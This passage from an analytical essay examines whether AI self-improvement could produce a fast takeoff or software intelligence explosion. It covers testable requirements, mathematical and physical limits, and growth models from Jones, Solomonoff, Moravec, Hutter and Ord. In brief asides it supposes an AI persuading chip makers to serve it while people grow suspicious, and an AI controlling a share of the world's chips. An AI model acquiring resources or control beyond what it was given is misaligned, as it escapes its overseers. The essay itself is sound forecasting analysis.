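Whether one project would leave all the others behind is a separate question. Yudkowsky thought this more likely if there were few leading projects, if they published little, and if their AIs were too different to share improvements. He leaned towards a single winner, mainly because he expected very large returns. In his deliberately extreme example, a simple trick delivers superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, and no rival is likely to find it in that time. But a fast takeoff doesn't require a single winner, since AIs that trade improvements might advance just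 as quickly together.

### Six requirements that evidence can test

Six requirements for a fast takeoff remain after these objections. Some are on Kruel's list, and others come from the difference between starting self-improvement and finishing it within weeks.

A fast takeoff would require AI to do all of the research. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that an AI that reaches human level at one task frees people to work on others. This helps, but the remaining tasks limit the speedup. Suppose a project would take people ten years, and AI can do 90% of the work instantly. The remaining tenth still takes a year, even if everyone works on it. If AI does 99%, the project takes about five weeks. An AI that chose research problems, ran the experiments and produced better AI without help would suggest that this requirement can be met. If people kept having to do some necessary part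 of the work, that would count against this.

Returns also have to stay above break-even, meaning that each improvement raises the AI's research ability by more than it raises the work needed for the next. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Intelligence explosion*, returns must be fast and consistent "over an extended period". If each round raises ability by 20%, a thousandfold increase takes 38 rounds. We could test whether returns stay above break-even by holding computing power and human staff fixed and measuring whether equal gains come at ever shorter intervals. If the intervals lengthened, returns would be below break-even.

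Computing power, experiments and chip-making must not hold the AI back. Kruel imagined it having to buy shares in chip manufacturers and persuade them to make better processors, while people became suspicious. A reader of his essay *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* answered that an AI with a convincing business plan could get huge resources on credit. But money alone can't build a chip factory in a week, so a takeoff that fast would have to rely mostly on existing chips. A useful test is to give a research project many more AI researchers but no more chips. Chips are the bottleneck if the new researchers mostly wait for their turn to run experiments, but not if progress speeds up almost in proportion to the number of researchers.

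The generation time, meaning the time between each system and its working successor, has to be short and keep shrinking. Ord calls it a neglected but pivotal parameter in any intelligence explosion. To fit ten rounds into four weeks, the AI would have to complete one every 2.8 days on average. A record of generation times would show whether this is happening.

A fast takeoff would require ample room for improvement below any ceiling set by physics, mathematics or the available hardware. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes foom as a rise from, for example, the capability of one person to that of human civilization, and considers such scenarios improbable. A reader asked why software couldn't provide the improvement, since Einstein was vastly more productive than an average person even though his brain did no more computation. One possible answer is that differences in intelligence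 come from harmful mutations. Einstein might then have had fewer defects than most people, which wouldn't show that much better minds are possible. Large, continuing gains on unchanged hardware would be evidence that there is room for improvement, while a ceiling would probably be near if gains levelled off despite more effort.

Finally, the AI has to tell real gains from apparent ones. Suppose 10% of the changes it tries are real improvements, and its test accepts 90% of these but also 20% of the useless or harmful changes. Only a third of the accepted changes will be real improvements. If real improvements later make up only 1% of the changes it tries, that share falls to about 4% with the same test. The test therefore has to become more accurate as improvements become harder to find. Gains that also appear on new tasks, which the AI didn't use to select its changes, would be evidence that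 it meets this requirement, and gains that disappear on those tasks would be evidence that it doesn't.

A software explosion can take months or years, so it needs only weaker versions of most of these requirements. It still fully needs returns above break-even, because it has no hardware growth to make up for poor returns.

| Requirement | Fast takeoff | Software explosion |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the research | All of it, as even a small human share takes too long | Nearly all software research, with people doing a small share |
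| Returns above break-even | Needed over many rounds | Needed with computing power fixed |
| No bottleneck from chips or experiments | Experiments must finish within hours or days | Existing chips must be enough, but experiments can take weeks |
| Short, shrinking generation time | Usually days or less | Can stay at weeks or months if the gain per round grows |
| Room below the ceiling | Enough to go far beyond human ability | Enough for a sustained acceleration |
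| Telling real gains from apparent ones | Accurate and very quick tests | Accurate tests, which can be slower and involve people |

These six depend on one another, so multiplying separate probabilities for them would repeat the earlier mistake. For example, a quick, accurate test of improvement would also shorten the generation time and keep the AI from using computing power to build on failed changes.

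## Limits from mathematics and physics

Mathematics or physics might rule out self-improvement, cap how far it can go, or slow it down. A cap would prevent a fast takeoff only if it were close to human level, and a slowdown would do so only if it made the process take much longer than a few weeks.

### The bootstrap fallacy

The oldest objection is that AI researchers tried for half a century to write programs that would keep learning and improving themselves, and every one stalled at a disappointingly low level. Some concluded that no machine can improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, accepted that the programs had all stalled but asked whether every possible program must.

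Hall used the word "universality" for a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. An AI might match people without reaching that level. If people can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI can build another equal, but it doesn't follow that either can build anything better. Hall expected that ten years of improvements in chip speed would let the same AI do a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but the extra speed wouldn't help it improve itself if it could never find a better design.

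One argument against universality is that inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some explanations over others, prevents any practical learner from being fully general. A learner needs a strong bias to learn quickly, and that bias helps only where it fits the facts. With a weak bias it could learn almost anything, but too slowly to be useful.

Hall replied that a scientific community escapes this problem. Individual scientists get stuck in their habits of thought, but their habits differ, and sooner or later someone's bias fits. He saw no upper bound on what science can learn, so software that works like a scientific community shouldn't have one either. This is a good answer to the claim that unlimited self-improvement is impossible, but it doesn't show that the process would be quick, since science took centuries to get this far. Hall concluded that takeoff would need a whole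 community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and would therefore be slower than others had imagined. The delay could be short if there were enough chips to run many copies of the first such AI, but identical copies would share one bias, so someone would have to make them differ.

### A compiler that compiles itself

The optimizing compiler is a clear case of self-application whose gains soon run out. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggests that a compiler applied to its own code might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, and that after a few more rounds the gain would be zero. With these illustrative figures, the first two rounds together make the compiler about 24% more efficient, and later rounds would add almost nothing.

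In Yudkowsky's version, the compiler gains nothing from optimizing itself a second time, because the faster compiler produces the same output. If the compiler searches for improvements under a time limit, the faster version can search a little further and may make a small second gain. But it still looks for the same kinds of improvement. Feedback alone therefore doesn't produce a takeoff, because the changes also have to make the system better at finding changes. The example doesn't show whether an AI that can do research would stall in the same way.

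### Rewrites that come with a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can change any part of itself. It starts with one part that deals with the outside world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms, the statements it treats as true, describe its hardware, its own code, its information about its surroundings and how to calculate its expected reward. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now would bring a higher expected reward than keeping the present code. When it finds both, the program makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher too.

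If the machine keeps its present code, it can continue searching, so it has to prove that a rewrite is better than waiting for another one. This let Schmidhuber prove that each rewrite is the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources. Unlike the compiler, the machine can't get stuck by accepting a small gain that blocks a larger one.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change would help, can easily get stuck for lack of a proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. The machine must therefore ignore some helpful rewrites, even with unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, it must also ignore rewrites whose proofs take too long to find. If each step of a proof could go ten ways, there would be 10²⁰ candidate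 proofs of 20 steps, and checking a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. Schmidhuber's searcher reaches some long proofs much sooner by testing short programs that write proofs.

Even a better proof search wouldn't solve the main problem for present-day AI, which is that nobody knows how to write axioms precise enough for a useful proof. Whether a new training method produces a better language model depends on the text the model learns from and the tasks people later give it, and those are what the axioms would have to describe. Schmidhuber thought this mattered little, because where there is no proof "humans cannot do much either". But engineers constantly adopt changes without proof because they did well in tests, and later programs inspired by the Gödel machine do the same.

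Yampolskiy adds an obstacle based on Löb's theorem. Roughly, a consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an AI can't easily prove that a successor that reasons the same way will always be correct. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that a self-improving AI will keep its goals. But like Gödel's theorem, it restricts only an AI that requires proof.

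### Yampolskiy's other limits

By Rice's theorem, no program can test every possible program and correctly decide whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Yampolskiy counts being very intelligent as such a property. This would be a problem for an AI that searched blindly through all possible programs. He acknowledges that it doesn't apply to programs designed for a purpose, since the designer only has to understand those particular programs.

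A change may make an AI better at chess and worse at poker, and Yampolskiy notes that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. This is not always a problem, because even a weak chess player can have two programs play each other and count the wins. It is much harder to tell which of two AIs has the better research ideas. Yampolskiy also worries about bugs that do no harm at first, go unnoticed, and build up over generations until the AI misjudges its successors or breaks down. Better testing would reduce both problems but takes time, so they are more likely to slow self-improvement than to prevent it.

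Yampolskiy reports a proof by Mahoney about algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given piece of information. Suppose a program produces an improved version of itself, which produces another, and so on, with no information from outside. Anyone who has the first version can recreate the *n*th by repeating the process *n* times, so a full description of the *n*th version needs only the first version and the number *n*. Writing *n* takes about log₂(*n*) binary digits, so a million rounds add only about 20. Yampolskiy infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge.

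This is true of knowledge about the outside world, which a sealed-off program can't acquire, but not of skill. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning procedure are short, and AlphaZero became superhuman by working out their consequences. Mahoney's result also doesn't apply to an AI that reads, runs experiments or talks to people.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a certain problem, it could already solve that problem, because rewriting itself can be the first step. So no rewrite lets it solve anything it couldn't solve before. But by this standard, a program can already do anything it could eventually do, however long that takes. A program that would need a century to solve a problem directly, but can rewrite itself in a month and then solve it in a day, has improved in the sense that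 matters for takeoff.

He predicts that all self-improving systems will converge on the same design. If intelligence has a maximum, systems that reach it will shrink their code to run faster, until each is the smallest program with that ability. He expects this program to be a practical approximation of AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He allows for exceptions: intelligence may have no maximum, several programs may tie for smallest, or systems may specialise in different environments. He calls the prediction a theorem in one heading but offers it as an intuition from a thought experiment. Systems would probably never reach this design, because no general method can find the shortest program for a given task. The prediction is also about where self-improvement ends, and he thinks we are probably very far from that point.

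### Problems too hard to solve perfectly

Another objection comes from the theory of computational complexity. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The objection then runs as follows:

1. To improve its hardware and software, an AI has to lay out chips and decide where programs keep their data in memory.
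2. Finding the very best layout or memory allocation is, in general, NP-hard.
3. Every known method that guarantees the best answer can take exponentially longer as the problem grows.
4. More intelligence doesn't remove this growth, so even a very intelligent AI may be unable to find the optimal redesign of a large system.

Suppose an AI has to place 20 components in 20 positions and tries every arrangement. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so trying a billion a second would take 77 years. With one more component and one more position, it would take about 1,600 years. Cleverer methods are much faster, but the exact ones still become too slow as the number of components grows.

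Yampolskiy extends the point to thinking itself. He cites Conitzer and Sandholm, who showed that dividing thinking time optimally among several problems is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are easy to check). An AI therefore can't always work out how best to use its own mind. He also mentions that having the best solution to one version of a problem doesn't necessarily make a slightly changed version easier to solve optimally. This means one successful self-improvement need not make the next any easier.

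These limits concern perfect answers in the worst cases. Engineers make chips with nearly 100 billion transistors without finding a perfect layout. An AI likewise needs only a design better than its present one, and it can choose a regular design that is easy to lay out. Complexity theory also describes how the work grows as problems get larger, and it usually ignores constant factors. Yampolskiy notes that a program that runs 100 times faster may look no better by this measure. He still claims that, for problems we can solve only approximately, further improvement will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. This goes too far, since a better approximate method can give a better answer on the same computer.

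Good approximations also weaken the case for fast takeoff, because they leave less room for improvement. Suppose a computer has to pack blocks of data into as few equal memory banks as possible, which is NP-hard. A simple rule is to take the largest blocks first and put each into the first bank with room. For large jobs, this never needs more than about 22% more banks than the best possible packing, so a superintelligence could use at most about 18% fewer banks than this rule does. NP-hardness doesn't make self-improvement impossible, but there may be little left to improve in well-studied problems like this one. Large gains would have to come from problems where we don't know how far present methods are from the best, such as learning itself.

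### Thinking faster and thinking better

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considered an AI that runs faster without changing its methods. If everything it interacts with speeds up equally, only an outside clock would show the difference. If only the AI speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but gets no more observations. Its decisions should improve, though perhaps only up to a point.

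A perfect strategy for tic-tac-toe is easy to find, and once a computer has it, one a million times faster plays no better. Perfect chess also exists in theory, but it takes too much computation, so programs can keep getting closer without reaching it. For intelligence in general, Hutter uses a measure that averages an agent's performance over all environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. It runs from zero to one, with AIXI at the top.

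If intelligence has an upper bound, whether an intelligence explosion is still possible depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Hutter shows this by replacing a score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), which turns scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000 without changing the agents. He finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but points out that a tiny lead can decide a contest. The implications for takeoff depend on how much of the range lies above human level and what an AI could do with that extra intelligence. Hutter doubts that humans are near the upper bound but can't rule it out.

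He also thought that an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources "seems implausible", even with better algorithms. If he is right, there can be no software explosion. But he was picturing a virtual society that starts out much like ours, and he gave little argument for his view. A fixed amount of computing power limits how intelligent each member can become, but that limit could still be far above any human.

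### Prediction needs data

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tried to replace such general impressions with an analysis of one essential skill, prediction. He started from Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of improvement equals effort divided by resistance. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance rises in the same proportion as effort, intelligence grows at a constant rate.

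Benthall then asked what would happen to resistance in a system that predicts by Bayes' rule. Such a system starts with a prior, meaning the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, and revises it as data come in. It can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate the revision more accurately, until the calculation is perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
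- It could start with a better prior, but Benthall argues that it can't choose one intelligently, because any good reason to change the prior would have to come from data.
- It can get better data, which means interacting with the world.

Benthall concluded that an AI could gain little from changing its own algorithms, and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. But we can't infer how far away a limit is from the fact that resistance to improvement becomes infinite there. Exact Bayesian calculation is far too slow for most real problems, so there may be a lot of room for better approximations. An AI can also use data it already has to find out which network architectures learn well, which in practice achieves much of what choosing a better prior would. Benthall says his reasoning is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

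His argument about data is stronger, because some questions require a minimum number of observations however intelligent the observer is. Suppose an AI is testing whether a changed version of itself wins 51% of games against the old version or only 50%. If it fixes the number of games in advance and accepts a 5% risk of error either way, it needs about 27,000 games. Chess programs can play that many quickly, but if each trial is a research project that takes a week, running a thousand at a time would still take about half a year. Larger gains take far fewer trials to detect, so this limit slows an AI most when its improvements are small.

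### How efficient the brain already is

Physics also sets absolute limits on computation, through the speed of light and the heat that a computer gives off when it erases information. Hutter and Yampolskiy both think that today's computers are far from these limits. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell argues that evolution has already found most of the efficiency that practical hardware allows, which would be a more serious problem for the foom hypothesis.

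Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which he thinks is too little to perform such an operation reliably on any computer that erases information as it works. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might manage it, but he expects them to be larger, slower or more vulnerable to errors. He claims that brains are roughly Pareto-efficient, meaning that a designer can't improve one quality, such as energy use, without worsening another, such as speed, but not that they are close to the ultimate limit. An AI could make a different trade-off, such as gaining speed by using far more energy than any brain.

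Cannell also doubts that much better software exists. Evolution produced similar neural circuits in several distant lineages, and engineers have since arrived at neural networks too. He has found room for "a few" factors of ten of improvement, but thinks AI will need much of this just to reach human level. A reader who expects a slower kind of takeoff guessed that software alone might bring one to three factors of ten before progress had to wait for new hardware, but neither figure comes from a measurement.

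Another reader objected that if ape brains were also efficient, Cannell's argument would have ruled out the step from ape to human, and if they weren't, Cannell needs to explain what makes human brains different. Cannell describes the human brain as a standard primate brain, somewhat larger and trained for longer, and attributes most of the difference to the one-time gain from language and culture. That may be right, but it means that abilities can grow enormously while the efficiency of the hardware hardly changes, so efficiency is a poor guide to how far an AI could go.

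Cannell's estimate of how long training takes doesn't depend on that comparison. In 2023 he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. He assumed that each level above that would take ten times as many operations as the one before. If the human level takes 10²⁶, training the first level above it would occupy a million chips for almost 12 days. If the human level takes 10²⁴, the first two levels above it would take about 31 hours together, and the third almost 12 days more. An AI that controlled a hundredth of the chips would need a hundred times as long. Cannell accepts that more chips or better software would shorten these times. If each level does take ten times as many operations, the reader's one to three factors of ten would be enough for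 one to three levels without any extra computing power.

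## Mathematical models of repeated self-improvement

The limits set by mathematics and physics don't determine how quickly an AI would improve before reaching them. Growth models describe that speed with equations in which the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached. Most recent models adapt the economist Charles Jones's 1995 equation for the growth of ideas.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

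Jones's equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant reflecting researchers' productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress a year. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in technology halves the percentage by which the same number of researchers can improve it each year.

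With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate therefore keeps falling. Jones suggested that technology has still grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow exponentially too. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, each doubling of that number eventually brings λ/β doublings of technology, so this ratio measures the returns to research effort.

To apply the equation to AI, modellers usually assume that AI does all the research. They let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much research an AI does per unit of computing power. The AI workforce is then the computing power, C, multiplied by A, because a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with C × A gives:

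dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, k. The kind of growth then depends on the growth exponent, 1+λ−β:

- If it is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity.
- If it is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth.
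- If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, though growth never stops.

The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1. Doubling the AI workforce then more than doubles efficiency, which in turn more than doubles the workforce again. Eth and Davidson (2025) refer to this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* when they argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

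The letter *r* has different meanings in these papers. Ord uses it for the growth exponent. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use it for the returns to research effort, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it for similar ratios. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns are 1.2 but the growth exponent is 1.1. Mistaking 1.2 for the exponent would halve the predicted time to the singularity.

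### How alike the three kinds of growth look at first

Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and k is 1 a year. The table gives the number of years needed for each gain.

| Growth exponent | 2-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 2.06 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 2.59 | 9.95 | 29.8 |

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) gives the exact solution for any exponent of the form 1 + 1/*n*. After *t* years the level is (*n*/(*n* − *t*))^*n*, which becomes infinite when *t* equals *n*. In the top row the exponent is 1.1, so *n* is 10 and the level becomes infinite after ten years. With an exponent of 1.01 this takes 100 years, and a thousandfold gain takes 6.7 years, almost the same as with ordinary exponential growth.

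The rows are far apart by the millionfold column, but early on they are nearly the same. After one year the levels are 2.87, 2.72 and 2.59. A researcher with real data wouldn't know k in advance and would have to look for a change in the percentage growth rate. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, that rate has gone up by 26% in the top row and down by 21% in the bottom row. A laboratory that bought more chips or hired more people over the same period could easily produce a change of that size, so it is hard to tell from early data which row we are in.

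The pace depends on k as well as the exponent. If k were 1 a week instead of 1 a year, all the figures in the table would be in weeks, and a thousandfold gain would take only ten weeks even with an exponent of 0.9. If k were 1 a decade, the same gain would take 50 years even with an exponent of 1.1. More chips raise k, but if λ is 0.5, doubling k takes four times as many chips.

### Solomonoff and Moravec

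In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) started from the fact that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the cost falls at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, so it should halve every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Cheaper computing then buys more artificial computer scientists, who bring the cost down even faster.

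In Solomonoff's equations, the number of artificial computer scientists becomes infinite on a date that depends surprisingly little on spending. This takes less than five years if a year's budget would buy enough of them, at the starting price, to match the whole human field. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Solomonoff took the infinite value as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that date, but he thought it very likely that the field's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

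In Forethought's paper, Ord describes the idea as a series in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. In Jones's terms, this assumes that β is zero. But Ord points out that the chip industry has needed more and more labour and capital to sustain its doublings.

Solomonoff worried that he had been too cautious about how much the parts of a large machine could do together. Two scientists who work separately do about twice as much as one, but he expected the machine's parts to share their ideas in full detail and so do much more. This would mean a λ above 1, which Jones's model doesn't allow. A λ estimated from human teams may therefore not apply to AI. But λ could also be lower for AI, since many copies of one model may be especially likely to pursue the same idea.

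Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tried to find out how weak the feedback between knowledge and computing power could be and still produce a singularity. In his equations, computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate that depends on their total power, and knowledge makes computers better. If computing power grows exponentially with knowledge, there is a singularity. Moravec thought this assumption was "surely too optimistic", because a new discovery often makes an older one obsolete instead of adding to it. A singularity still occurs if computing power grows only with the square of knowledge, as it might if knowledge both improves each computer and increases their number. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity.

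### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Jones's equation can't produce one kind of growth that lies between these cases. Ord begins with the general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that links the speed of improvement to the level reached. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). There is a singularity if this total is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and it also requires f(A) to stay above zero, since otherwise growth would stop.

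With an exponent of 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take ten years in total. If f(A) is instead A × log(A), with natural logarithms and time in years, going from 2 to 4 takes 8.3 months, from 4 to 8 takes 4.9 months, and from 8 to 16 takes 3.5 months. The doublings keep getting quicker, but their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Growth is still very fast, with 1,000 doublings in about seven years and a million in about 14.

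Ord thinks this rule could apply if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because researchers learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had made a similar argument in 2003. He preferred this rule to exponents above 1 because he couldn't see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. But the rule covers a very narrow range of cases, and Ord acknowledges that growth could easily fall outside that range if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate work.

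### Improvement in rounds

More importantly, Ord points out that these equations treat improvement as continuous. In a differential equation, every tiny gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a better training method helps with research only once someone has trained a model with it. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to cross the room each time. In AI development, each step may take months or years.

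The results depend heavily on whether gains arrive continuously or in separate rounds. With a growth exponent of 2, a starting level of 1 and a rate constant of 1 a year, the level in the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If the gains arrive once a year instead, the level is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but the level remains finite after any number of rounds because each round adds only a finite amount.

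A singularity is possible only if the rounds themselves get shorter. In Forethought's paper, Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- Capability grows without bound from round to round, so that it eventually passes any level one could name.

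Rounds that halve in length each time meet the condition on time. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on fail it because their total length grows without limit, although slowly. The first ten take about three years, and the first 12,000 take about ten. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other.

Ord contrasts two cases to show how sharp the dividing line is. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. The lengths of the rounds have no finite total, so there is no singularity. In the second, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to capability. This process does reach a singularity, but only after about a century, and in the first ten years capability rises by only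 about 10.

We can therefore infer little from the theorem about danger or about speed on a human timescale. A fast takeoff requires only a large rise in capability within weeks, which could easily happen without a singularity. Generation time matters more directly, because even a finite rise within weeks requires short rounds of improvement.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. He estimates that it takes decades to design a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months to design a better training run, and seconds to design a better harness. Redesigning the harness is the quickest loop, but it changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that kept redesigning its own harness around the same model would probably make some improvements and then run out. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but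 if it's right, the slower loops determine how fast AI improves.

Doubling time can hide this limit. A one-month round that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-month round that quadruples it. If every round takes a month but the gain grows from 2-fold to 4-fold to 16-fold, the doubling time falls from a month to two weeks to one week. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training (the long initial training run on text) and for post-training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

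### Ceilings and phases

Jones's equation has no ceiling. Even with an exponent far below 1, efficiency eventually exceeds any level, though it may take an extremely long time. The usual way to add a ceiling is to subtract a term that is tiny at first and grows with capability:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling, and growth slows to zero as A approaches it. At 1% of the ceiling, an AI improves 99% as fast as it would without one, so the ceiling would be hard to detect from data collected at that stage. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) shows how the same equation could describe a universe with a limited number of useful facts, where each discovery leaves fewer to find.

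An intelligence explosion could stop well before it reached the limits of intelligence itself. Ord mentions the limits of silicon chips and neural networks, and training data that leaves out much of what people know but never write down. Explosions that began from different systems might also end at different levels. He thinks it is a mistake to assume the resulting system would be close to omniscient.

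Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling to sketch how an explosion might go:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. If each still brings the same percentage gain, capability grows exponentially again, at a machine's pace.
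4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Suppose capability doubles every year in the human phase and every month in the machine phase. A thousandfold gain then takes ten months instead of ten years. This would be a software explosion if it happened on a roughly fixed stock of chips, but it would be too slow for foom. This example assumes that each round brings the same percentage gain. If gains get harder to find faster than the AI's research ability grows, growth will start to slow as soon as the rounds stop getting shorter.

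### What a measurement can tell us

Ord argues that measuring returns over a few years can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation. Whether the blow-up condition holds depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, including levels nobody has observed. For example, the exponent might be 1.1 until an AI is a thousand times more efficient and 0.9 after that, or the reverse. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against, but he would also want to know whether the exponent is changing and how far generation times can fall.

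Rising growth rates on their own don't indicate a singularity. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and the pattern continued, it would rise about 310-fold in the first year but would never reach infinity in finite time.

Ord's other caveat is that AI progress could become dangerously fast without any explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup never increased, each year would bring ten years' worth of progress at the old pace. Safety research, company decisions and laws might not keep up, even if λ/β is below 1. This is a reason for people worried about AI not to rely too heavily on the argument for fast takeoff.

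### What the capability score measures

The derivation works because A has a clear meaning as research per unit of computing power. That meaning makes the result a model of an explosion in the amount of AI labour, rather than in intelligence. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because an AI can also work on making its successors more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of the two. That argument holds only if more researchers produce more research at the assumed rate.

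In Jones's model, a large enough number of weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as many tasks that depend on one another. Better software can increase the share of tasks that AI can do, which he calls capability, or the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks, which he calls efficiency.

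Neither greater capability nor greater efficiency is enough by itself in his model. The tasks left to people limit research even with unlimited copies of the AI, as in the earlier example of the ten-year project, though the limit is looser if tasks can partly replace one another. An AI that can do nearly every task but never becomes more efficient has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. A software explosion therefore needs returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency, and the lower of the two determines what happens in the long run. The explosion doesn't require full automation, because the share of tasks left to people can shrink fast enough for progress to accelerate, even though it never reaches zero.

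Using intelligence itself as A would avoid the problem of counting weak researchers, but nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. Even in chess, where we can easily rank programs, whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale. Programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential if we measure it by those odds.

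Ord shows that the choice of scale matters less for singularities than for other kinds of growth. If a score reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. But a score can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm grows more slowly than exponentially, as e^(*t*²) and *t*² do. A claim that AI progress is "super-exponential" therefore means little without a reason for using that particular scale.

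Some scores can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening, as Hutter's rescaled score would for a perfect agent. For example, the average number of tasks an AI completes between mistakes becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100%. Ord thinks the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, is this type of measure. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still be poor at learning new skills or at creative work.

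### What the models leave out

These equations have a mixed record of predicting real growth. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled human history with a similar loop, in which more people produce more inventions and inventions allow more people to live. This gives a growth exponent of 2. According to Sandberg, several authors found that world population had followed a curve of this kind, but it has departed from that curve since 1970. The equation left out the choices that lead people to have fewer children, and no one could have told from the earlier data when those choices would start to matter.

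Sandberg still defends such models, arguing that Newton's theory of gravity also gives infinite values in some situations and physicists use it everywhere else. He criticises economists for choosing equations that rule out explosive growth just because infinite knowledge is impossible, since an equation can describe the early stages of growth well and fail later. He thinks these models are mainly useful for making people state their assumptions and showing how the outcome changes with them.

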